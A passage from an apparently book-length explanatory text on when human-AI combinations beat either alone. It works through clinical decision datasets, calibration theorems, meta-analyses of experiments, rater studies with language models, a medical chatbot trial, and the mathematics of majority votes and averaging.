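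People sometimes do abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed, perhaps because they looked at the scan again. Theorem 4 allows for this. A case marked 001 means that both judges were wrong and the decision was right, while 110 means that somebody overruled two right answers. The cost of overruling agreement is therefore Pr(110) − Pr(001), and synergy holds exactly when both corrections exceed that cost:

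Pr(101) − Pr(010) > cost of overruling agreement

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > cost of overruling agreement

These theorems are reliable because they hold however people reach their judgements, but for the same reason they cannot explain why one group of doctors catches an AI's mistakes and another does not.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied the theorems to seven existing sets of medical decisions. In each set, a clinician gave a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Three of the sets show the range of outcomes. In one, 12 radiologists read MRI scans of knees; in another, 21 specialists classified growths in video clips of the bowel (colorectal endoscopy); and in the third, orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures in X-rays of the spine. The entries are numbers of decisions, and the percentages are calculated from these counts.

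| Pattern | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 947 | 6,464 | 161 |
| 000 | 82 | 1,126 | 4 |
| 101 | 202 | 954 | 45 |
| 010 | 238 | 251 | 9 |
| 011 | 46 | 827 | 38 |
| 100 | 21 | 540 | 5 |
| 001 | 1 | 245 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 | 173 | 16 |
| Person right | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| AI right | 80% | 73% | 78% |
| Final decision right | 77% | 80% | 88% |

In the knee study, human correction failed. When the final decision followed the radiologist against the AI, the AI was right 238 times and wrong 202 times. Algorithmic correction worked. When the final decision followed the AI against the radiologist, the AI was right 46 times and wrong 21 times, so its advice helped the radiologists a little. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI alone would have been 80% accurate, compared with 77% for the radiologists using its advice.

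The radiologists had room to improve on the AI's accuracy. They were right and the AI wrong in 14% of the decisions, and the two sets of errors were close to independent. Always choosing the correct answer when the radiologists and the AI disagreed would have given an accuracy of about 95%. But the radiologists settled only 248 of the 507 disagreements correctly, about what chance would produce.

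The endoscopists did better, though they had less room to improve. Always choosing correctly between their own first diagnosis and the AI's would have raised their accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. When the two disagreed, they chose correctly 69% of the time. They were right in 954 cases and wrong in 251 when they kept their own diagnosis, and right in 827 and wrong in 540 when they switched to the AI's. They also overruled 245 wrong diagnoses and 173 right ones on which they and the AI had agreed, which helped a little more. Their final decisions were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for their first diagnoses and 73% for the AI.

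The X-ray study needs Theorem 4 because its doctors sometimes abandoned an answer they shared with the AI, 16 times when it was right and only 10 times when it was wrong. That was a net loss of 6 correct decisions. Human correction of the AI gained 36 decisions and algorithmic correction of the doctors gained 33, so after that loss the doctors' final answers included 30 more correct decisions than the AI's and 27 more than their own first answers. The final decisions were right 88% of the time, and the gain was the largest of the seven, although the study covered only 288 decisions.

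Synergy appeared in three of the seven sets. The third was a study of ulcerative colitis, where the gain over the clinicians alone was about 1.5 points. Those clinicians rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it (345 times to 174). They still achieved synergy because the advice they accepted was useful, and because they were right in most of the disagreements where they kept their own judgement.

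The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and slightly less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can prevent synergy because users who come to rely on it stop catching its mistakes.

The counts support the pattern but don't fit the explanation well. In the knee study, the final decision followed the radiologist in 440 of the 507 disagreements. In the other three failures, it followed the clinician in 68% to 74% of disagreements. If anything, these people trusted the AI too little. A simpler explanation is that when the AI is the better judge, the risk exceeds the opportunity, so most disagreements come from the person's mistakes. Clinicians who keep their own answer in most disagreements will then usually keep a wrong one unless they are good at telling when they are right, and they have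 to be more selective as the AI gets better.

Seven sets are also too few to establish a pattern like this, and nobody assigned strong and weak AIs to clinicians at random. The AI was simulated in five of the seven, and both studies that used a real system found synergy. One of the failures was also very close. In a study of inflammation in the small bowel, human correction failed by 336 to 350. If you tossed a fair coin 686 times, the result would miss an even split by at least that much more often than not.

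### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that following whichever judge is more confident in each case can produce worse results than relying on either judge alone, even when both report their confidence with complete honesty.

Honesty here means calibration. A judge is calibrated if, among all the scans to which the judge gives a 75% chance of a tumour, 75% do contain one. The construction in their proof yields a small example. Take nine scans:

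| Scans | Truth | Radiologist's chance of a tumour | Program's chance of a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 1 | Tumour | 1/3 | Certain |
| 6 | Tumour | Certain | 3/4 |

The radiologist and the program are both calibrated. The radiologist cannot tell the first three scans apart, and one of the three has a tumour. The program gives the same estimate for the two healthy scans and the last six, and six of those eight have tumours. Each reports a tumour whenever its estimated chance is above a half, so the radiologist gets 8 of the 9 scans right and the program gets 7.

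We could also follow the more confident judge, meaning the one whose estimate is further from a half. On the two healthy scans that is the program, and it is wrong. The rule gets the other seven scans right, so it ties with the worse judge. If we add nine more scans of the same kind with the judges' roles swapped, each judge is right on 15 of the 18 scans, while the rule is right on only 14.

Anyone with the records of these 18 scans could write a rule that gets all of them right, because the scan was healthy whenever one judge's figure was 1/3 and the other's was 3/4. But this pattern might not hold in another hospital. Suppose that a radiologist there confuses three tumours with six healthy scans, and the program confuses the same three tumours with one healthy scan. On those three scans, the radiologist's figure is again 1/3 and the program's is 3/4. Both judges are still calibrated, but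 now every scan with this pair of figures shows a tumour.

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a fixed rule for turning the judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no is at least as accurate as the *worst* judge in every setting, it essentially always follows the same judge. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident judge are each less accurate than the worst judge in some settings. Knowing only the judges' overall accuracies is even less informative, because two judges with the same pair of accuracies can share a lot of their errors or only a few.

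The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that combinations usually fail. The setting in which a given rule fails may be rare in practice. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only the probabilities, whereas a radiologist who settles a disagreement can look at the scan again.

Peng and colleagues describe three ways out:

1. One judge may be certain. A calibrated judge who is certain is always right, so a procedure can safely follow one judge by default and let the other step in only when certain. This is close to the strict threshold that Grove and Meehl set for broken-leg cases. Real people, however, are sometimes certain and wrong.
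2. The judges' errors may be independent, which makes a majority vote among enough better-than-chance judges more accurate than any one of them. With a person and an AI, nobody can count on this.
3. Somebody may have records of how the two judges' answers relate to each other and to the truth, as in the 18 scans.

### Errors that offset each other

Good records are often missing, especially when the AI or the task is new. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a person can safely do without them. They define complementarity as a gain over the person alone, so they guarantee augmentation, not synergy.

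A person has to estimate a number, such as the volume of a tumour, and wants a low mean squared error. They know how accurate their own estimates are. They can also see how closely the AI's estimates move with their own, because that only requires running the AI on a lot of cases. But they don't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. If the two sets of estimates rise and fall together, that may be because both track the truth or because both contain the same errors.

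Suppose the AI's estimate of the tumour's size is higher than the person would have predicted from their own. The tumour may be larger than the person thought, which is a reason to raise their estimate. But if the two tend to err in the same direction, the AI's high figure may also mean that something in the image has misled them both upwards, which is a reason to lower it. The person cannot tell which way to adjust without knowing which effect is stronger.

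If the errors are negatively correlated, the conflict disappears. When the AI errs high the person tends to err low, so a surprisingly high figure from the AI gives two reasons to go up. Byun and Wilder prove that a cautious adjustment then always helps:

new estimate = own estimate + b × (AI's estimate − the part of it predictable from one's own)

Here b is a small positive number. The guarantee requires that the AI's estimates rise with the truth by at least some minimum amount and that the two judges' errors are not positively correlated. The new estimate then has a lower expected squared error than the person's own in every situation the person considers possible.

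For positively correlated errors, they work out exactly how much overlap a guaranteed gain can survive. They measure how strongly two quantities move together by their covariance. The condition is:

largest possible covariance of the two errors < smallest possible covariance of the AI's estimates with the truth × the noise share of the person's estimates

The noise share is the fraction of the variance in the person's estimates that comes from noise. If the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 5 and the noise share is one fifth, the covariance of the errors has to stay below 1. A more precise person has a smaller noise share, and so can tolerate less overlap. Under uncertainty, the AI is therefore safest to use where the person is weakest, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to pair the best experts with AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a different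 model and also finds that overlap does harm. The more information the person and the AI have in common, the narrower the range of AI ability at which together they can do better than either alone.

Full records remove the difficulty here too. Byun and Wilder show that if the person knows how both sets of estimates relate to the truth, any useful information that the AI's estimate adds to the person's own will reduce the error, whether the errors are positively or negatively correlated. Negative correlation is a substitute for knowing the AI's quality, so their result does not imply that every successful combination needs it. The endoscopists achieved synergy even though they and their AI were wrong on the same cases about twice as often as independent errors would imply.

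Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to see which kind of correlation occurs in practice. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They then tried prompts that told the model to correct for likely human errors or to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 attempts, the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments, produced a negative correlation. There, the cautious adjustment reduced the error by about 6%.

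The first of those correlations is somewhat suspect. The human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514. If they were probabilities of yes-or-no events, always forecasting 50% would have given an error of only 0.25. Forecasts this inaccurate may be a poor guide to how a competent forecaster's errors correlate with an AI's. The social science correlation is more believable, and it is also positive.

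### Checking before the truth is known

All of these conditions depend on who was right, which Ferrario and colleagues raise as a difficulty for the whole idea of synergy. Nobody can calculate synergy when the decision is being made, and if the right answer were known then, there would be no need to consult the AI.

They reply by treating synergy as a fact about a procedure's record. If radiologists using a program in a particular way have repeatedly done better than either radiologists or the program alone, that is evidence that the procedure is reliable for this task, and a patient who cannot check the diagnosis has some reason to accept it. The evidence can go out of date, because developers update programs, users learn, and the mix of patients changes. It also applies only to that way of working, so a record from radiologists who wrote down their own reading first would not carry over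 to radiologists who see the program's mark from the start.

A hospital can limit how much it might gain from a second judge without knowing any of the right answers. On a yes-or-no question, the opportunity and the risk add up to the rate of disagreement, so the smaller of the two is at most half that rate. If a radiologist and a program disagree on 6% of scans, no way of choosing between their answers can beat the better of them by more than 3 percentage points, and the hospital can decide whether that would be worth the cost of a second reading. A high rate of disagreement leaves room for a gain but doesn't guarantee one. The knee radiologists disagreed with their AI a third of the time and gained nothing over it.

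Once outcomes start to arrive, the hospital can fill in the three digits. Campagner and colleagues recommend that institutions monitor these patterns, along with rates of disagreement and correction. The hospital has to record the radiologist's own answer before the program's appears, or the first digit will be missing. It also has to find out whether the patients it cleared had tumours. If only patients with a suspicious report get a biopsy, tumours that the program flagged and the radiologist wrongly dismissed won't be counted, and human correction will look better than it is. Following up a random sample of the cleared patients would fix this, at some expense.

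The hospital still can't tell from this which judge is right about today's scan. Past cases can help only if the hospital sorts them by something it can know before learning who was right, such as how confident each judge was, or whether the radiologist had read a surgeon's note that the program had not.

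## How often human-AI combinations succeed in experiments

Researchers usually know the right answers in an experiment, so they can compare the scores of the person, the AI and the combination. They have done this well over a hundred times, and the results vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any one case.

### The experiments up to mid-2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74. To qualify, a paper had to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many papers don't measure the AI alone, which makes it impossible to tell whether the combination achieved synergy or only augmentation. The requirement also excludes tasks that either a person or an AI cannot do alone. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, many of which tested several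 versions of a procedure, for a total of 370 comparisons, or effects.

Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also includes a small correction for small samples. The baseline is people alone when measuring augmentation, and the better of people alone and AI alone when measuring synergy. The standard deviation measures how far participants typically are from their average. If the standard deviation of their accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.2 means that the combination did 2 points better than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But the same 2-point gain gives a g of 0.4 if the standard deviation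 is only 5 points, so g can be large because the participants performed very similarly.

The average g was −0.23 when combinations were compared with the better of people or AI alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), and 0.64 when they were compared with people alone (0.53 to 0.74). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average combination would score 2.3 points below the better of the two and 6.4 points above people alone. The average combination therefore achieved augmentation without synergy, as Melton's counsellors did with their table of grades.

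The loss is the more reliable of the two figures. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single effect, experiment or paper was left out, and tests found no sign of publication bias. For the gain over people alone, the same tests found that less precise studies tended to report larger gains, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for this, so 0.64 may be too high.

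Although the average effect is a loss, the combination beat the better of the human or AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy. Some of those wins and losses will be luck. But Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between effects is real, and that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. So someone who knew only that a hospital was about to combine a radiologist with an AI program could predict very little about the result.

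### Who was stronger to begin with

Much of the useful information is in the breakdown of the effects. A positive number in the table means the human-AI combination did better than the baseline.

| | Effects | g against the better of the two | g against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| People stronger than the AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| AI stronger than people | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
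| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

(Where people were stronger, both columns use people as the baseline and ought to agree. The small difference comes from the statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 effects separately, both figures were 0.39.)

On average, combinations achieved synergy when people were the better judges and fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better. The seven clinical datasets showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers ran. The AI was stronger in two-thirds of the effects, and if it had been stronger in only half of them, the average would have been close to zero.

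In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite the experiment on fake hotel reviews and birds, which used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for both tasks. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone only on the birds, where people were more accurate than the AI.

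A simpler explanation may be that people start from their own answer and change it in some cases. People who are better than the AI then begin at the level the combination has to beat, so any net benefit from the advice counts as synergy, while people who are worse must first close the whole gap. The averages fit this explanation. People improved more with a stronger AI (0.74) than with a weaker one (0.40), but they still finished 0.54 below the stronger AI, having closed only a little over half the gap. The review used average scores, which cannot show whether people were also worse at choosing when to follow the advice.

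The difference between decision and creation tasks is harder to interpret. Creation tasks produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image, while decision tasks produce a choice or a number. The difference between them was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, because its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits combinations because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the AI.

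Another explanation is that the AI was weaker at creation tasks. On those tasks the combinations beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by 0.52, which suggests that people were usually the stronger side. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, so their analysis does not show whether task type still matters after accounting for which side was stronger. Language models have become much better at writing since then, so a review of new experiments could find different results.

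Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess a patient, and accuracy was 93%, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI handled the images on which it predicted it would do better than a person and passed the rest to people. Together they scored 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited an AI's summaries, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone. Two successes out of three is encouraging, but the average effect (0.22) is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

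Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn that most of the experiments predate frontier language models and that many used simple classifiers, so the averages may not describe collaboration with current systems. For 65 of the 370 effects, the experimenters simulated the AI rather than using a working system.

The average result improved over the period, from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Other figures in the review suggest that this may be because the later experiments happened to use AI that was weaker compared with their participants, rather than because teamwork improved. From 2020 to 2022, the gain over people alone stayed about the same, while the combinations went from doing somewhat worse than the AI alone to doing much better.

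### Feedback

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers to see what participants could have learned. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer after each case.

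In studies with feedback, human-AI combinations had an average g of 0.12 relative to the better of the human or AI alone, compared with −0.17 in studies without feedback. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and call the evidence tentative.

Feedback made more difference when the AI also explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made almost no difference on average. When Berger and colleagues split those effects by feedback, the average was 0.30 for participants who had both explanations and feedback (the interval includes zero) and −0.31 for those who had explanations alone (the interval excludes zero). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

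Suppose a program flags a patch on a scan and lists its ragged edge as the reason, and the radiologist later learns that the patch was a scar. After a few such cases, the radiologist might know when to discount that reason. A radiologist who never learns the outcome can judge the explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

But the reanalysis compares different studies, none of which randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provided feedback may also have paid participants for accuracy, for example, and the pay could have produced the better results. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the earlier review's factors added in turn, and the direction of the result did not change, but this cannot rule out factors that nobody recorded. The evidence is also limited. Of the 370 effects, the 98 with feedback all came from those 10 studies, and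 only 24 combined feedback with explanations.

An experiment could test the idea directly by showing a random half of its participants the right answers. Even if feedback helped in the experiment, some workplaces could not easily provide it. A radiologist who clears a patient may not learn for years, if ever, whether the patient had a tumour.

### Choosing by confidence

Xu and colleagues tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, against more than 420 members of the public recruited online. The questions covered general and specialist knowledge, facts that people can look up, long texts, and spotting deception. On the 952 questions kept for the final test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for choosing between the two answers were right 69.3% of the time.

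That gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the true gain were this size, a study like theirs would have a 5.4% chance of detecting it, barely higher than its chance of a false positive. The result is therefore compatible with no gain.

The rules chose between the human and model answers based on confidence. The model answered each question 20 times, stating its confidence each time, and the participants also rated their own confidence. Xu and colleagues used separate questions to adjust both sets of ratings so that, for example, answers rated 70% would be right about 70% of the time. Depending on the rule, the human answer was used whenever the model was unsure, or only if the people were also confident. The rules kept the model's answer on 93% to 99% of the questions.

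The model's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly overall and did not predict them at all on the questions about deception, where a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence. Even a good measure of the model's uncertainty would not be enough to decide which questions to pass to people. Xu and colleagues examined 122 of the test questions on which the model was least confident. The model got 37.7% of them right, and the unaided participants got 28.4%. Questions that were hard for the model were mostly hard for people too, so a rule that passes every low-confidence question to people will usually lower accuracy.

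A perfect chooser would have got 53.3% of those 122 questions right, so there was still room to improve. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, about level with the model. Most of the improvement came on questions where the model was right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. Participants mostly improved by agreeing with the model, which adds nothing for anyone who already has its answer.

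A second method was to split each question into smaller ones and ask people only about those the model was unsure of. This helped with long texts and factual searches, where the parts were fairly independent. It did not help with spotting deception. When given a conversation about gardening with a possibly deceptive assistant, the model produced subtasks about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

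The content of a question may be a better guide than confidence to whether to rely on the person or the model. On one of the deception sets, people noticed manipulative social tactics, while the model detected technical threats. On factual questions, people did well when a single search was enough, and the model was better at those that took several steps. Shi and colleagues later tried a rule that used content to choose between the person's answer and the model's. It corrected more of the model's mistakes than a rule based on how consistently the model answered, but it also overruled more of the model's correct answers.

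The participants were not specialists, and some questions required advanced scientific knowledge. A physicist might have known the answer to many of the physics questions that both the model and the participants got wrong.

### Assisted people caught fewer errors

The study by Shi and colleagues, released in October 2026, was larger, with 416 raters making 35,613 judgements on the 3,957 questions. People and model were also more evenly matched. Unaided groups of three scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%, whereas the model in Xu and colleagues' study was 19 points more accurate than the public. Even so, the rules for choosing between people and model averaged about 0.3 points below the better of the two. Choosing perfectly between them would have scored 78.0%.

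Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance would help the raters. Three raters answered each question without help, three more answered it with one kind of assistance, and another three with a second kind. The first kind showed three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, in random order and with the model's confidence hidden. The second used Google's Gemini to split the question into parts. Gemini filled in the parts it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and the rater had to answer the rest.

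Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates. On the questions Gemini got wrong alone, it fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks.

Sonnet alone was wrong on about 1,373 questions. Unaided groups got about 504 of those right, and groups shown Sonnet's candidates got about 283, so 221 possible corrections were lost. On the questions Sonnet got right, the assisted groups answered about 189 more correctly than the unaided groups. The two changes nearly cancel in the overall figure, but the lost corrections matter to anyone who wants people to catch the AI's mistakes. Someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet's answer and the group's would have scored about 72% with assisted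 groups, compared with 78% with unaided ones.

On Gemini's subtasks, the raters' overall accuracy rose by 2 points, but they became worse at catching Gemini's errors. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy would have judged the assistance a success.

The effects of assistance also varied widely between question sets. Both kinds raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that needed a factual search. The assistant could not search the web, though the version of Sonnet in the comparison could. Raters judging whether detailed plans of action were unsafe recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, but 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

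In many cases the right answer was on the screen. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other candidates was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of AI lies, and 16% on a set about people's preferences between responses. They could not see which answer Sonnet ranked first. With Gemini there was often nothing left for the rater to add. On the set about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. (Why people accept wrong advice is a separate question, and one with its own experiments.)

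These differences are not causal estimates, because Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions as separate online studies and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. The people who signed up for each study may have differed. For example, only 11 raters judged the plans without help, so a few unusually careful people could account for much of the difference there. "Wrong" also refers to the answer the model gave when it worked alone, which was not always the advice the rater saw.

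Still, I expect the drop in corrections is at least partly real, because it appeared with both models and both kinds of assistance, and Xu and colleagues had found a similar imbalance. Its size is uncertain, and independent researchers cannot reanalyse the ratings because Shi and colleagues have not released them.

Shi and colleagues corrected two data errors before publishing, each large enough to change the conclusion, and their account is a useful warning for studies of this kind. The unaided condition had mistakenly included some ratings from before they built their platform. On one set, this gave it more than seven votes per question, against about three in the other conditions. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful there when it was not. On another set, their software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected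 format, and this accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's subtasks.

### Members of the public and medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups, which avoids the problem of different people signing up for different conditions. Three groups each used a different chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

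Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were worried about. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

When given the whole scenario directly, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so the combination did not achieve even augmentation. Because participants were randomly assigned,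 these differences are good evidence that the chatbots did not help these people and made them worse at identifying conditions.

A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of these, the participant's first message left out important details, which came up later in only 7 of the 16. The chatbots also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

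Participants also left out relevant suggestions at the end of the conversation. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which 34% were relevant. Participants then listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

The 94.9% figure depends on a complete description written by doctors, whereas a patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention. The gap between the chatbot alone and the person using it therefore measures how much information is lost in conversation. It does not show that removing the person would have produced a correct diagnosis. The comparison with the control group is the fair test of whether to offer people such a chatbot.

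According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues conclude that current language models are not ready for direct patient care. But the three models they tested date from spring 2024 and were nearly two years old when the trial was published. A newer chatbot may ask better questions before it suggests anything, which would address part of the problem, but the trial cannot show how much.

A chatbot's high score on medical exam questions does not guarantee that people will do well when they use it. Bean and colleagues also gave the chatbots multiple-choice questions from medical exams, matched to the ten scenarios. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants,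 and their scores only weakly predicted where real people would struggle. Developers will therefore have to test a new model with members of the public to find out whether it helps them.

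## Pooling many judgements whose errors differ

In most of the experiments so far, one person saw one AI's answer and then decided whether to follow it. Pooling avoids that decision because a fixed rule, such as a vote or an average, combines the judgements. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) calls this the wisdom of crowds and distinguishes it from collective intelligence, in which group members respond to each other. As with two judges, a pool can beat its best member only if the members make different mistakes.

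### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. His jury theorem has two conditions. The jurors must be competent, meaning that each is right more often than not. They must also be independent, so that one juror's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. If n jurors (an odd number) are each right with probability p, then:

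chance that the majority is right = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k above n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k jurors are right. With three jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the sum is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. A majority of 11 such jurors would be right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 would be right 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority of 101 jurors who are each right 40% of the time would be right only 2% of the time.

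A majority vote can also be more accurate than the best individual voter. If three independent radiologists are right on 80%, 75% and 70% of scans, their majority vote is right on 84.5%. But if their accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority vote is right on only 79%, so the hospital would do better to ask the first radiologist alone.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If one scan in ten contains a shadow that misleads every reader, and each reader is right on two-thirds of the other scans, each is still right on 60% of all scans. A majority vote among many readers will get almost all of the other scans right but every shadowed one wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90% however many readers the hospital adds.

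Real votes lose part of their gain in this way. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority votes over their diagnoses were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if the errors had been independent.

Language models can share so many errors that pooling their answers is no better than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When several models failed on the same question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer.

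### Averages

For numbers, an exact identity takes the place of the jury theorem. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the guesses

The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and the guesses are 80, 110 and 125. The errors are −20, 10 and 25, and their squares average 375. The mean guess is 105, and the guesses differ from it by 25, 5 and 20, so the spread is 350. The squared error of the mean guess is therefore 375 − 350 = 25. The mean guess is off by 5, half the error of the best individual guess.

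This identity rearranges the earlier split of error into bias and noise, with several people's guesses in place of one radiologist's repeated readings. It holds for any set of numbers, so the guesses need not be independent. Since the spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. The best contributor may still be more accurate than the average.

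Averaging cancels errors in different directions but leaves any bias that the guessers share. If every guess were 20 higher, at 100, 130 and 145, the spread would still be 350, but the average squared error of the guesses would be 975, so the squared error of their average would be 625. The average would miss by 25, while one guesser would be exactly right. The imaginary radiologist and program both overestimated their tumour, so averaging their figures gave a worse answer than the program's own.

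More spread doesn't by itself make the average more accurate, because a wild guess also raises the average squared error. If the first guesser had said 20 instead of 80, the spread would rise from 350 to 2,150, but the average would fall to 85 and miss by 15. A new member helps the pool when their error offsets the others' errors, which a very different guess may not do.

### Why more copies stop helping

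How fast noise shrinks as a pool grows depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. Suppose n judges are equally noisy, each with variance s² (the square of the noise), and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum has n terms of s², one per judge, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one per ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

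Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the remaining variance as a share of one judge's variance.

| Correlation | 2 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 52% | 46% | 41% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between the errors of two leading models. At that correlation, two independent judges are better than any number of correlated ones. Copies of a program that always gives the same answer have a correlation of 1, so adding copies doesn't reduce the error. Pooling one chatbot's many answers to the same question removes their random variation but none of the error they share. The formula covers only noise, so any shared bias adds further error.

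Adding a weaker judge whose errors differ can then help more than adding another strong one. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about forecasters. Averaging ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of a single model's error variance, and ninety more models would only reduce that to 60%. Adding one person with twice a model's error variance would reduce it to 55% if the person's errors were unrelated to the models'. But if the person's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with each model's, as Shi and colleagues measured for people and a model, the variance would stay at 64%.

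A pool can weight its members instead of counting them equally. For two judges without bias, giving some weight to the worse one reduces the error only if:

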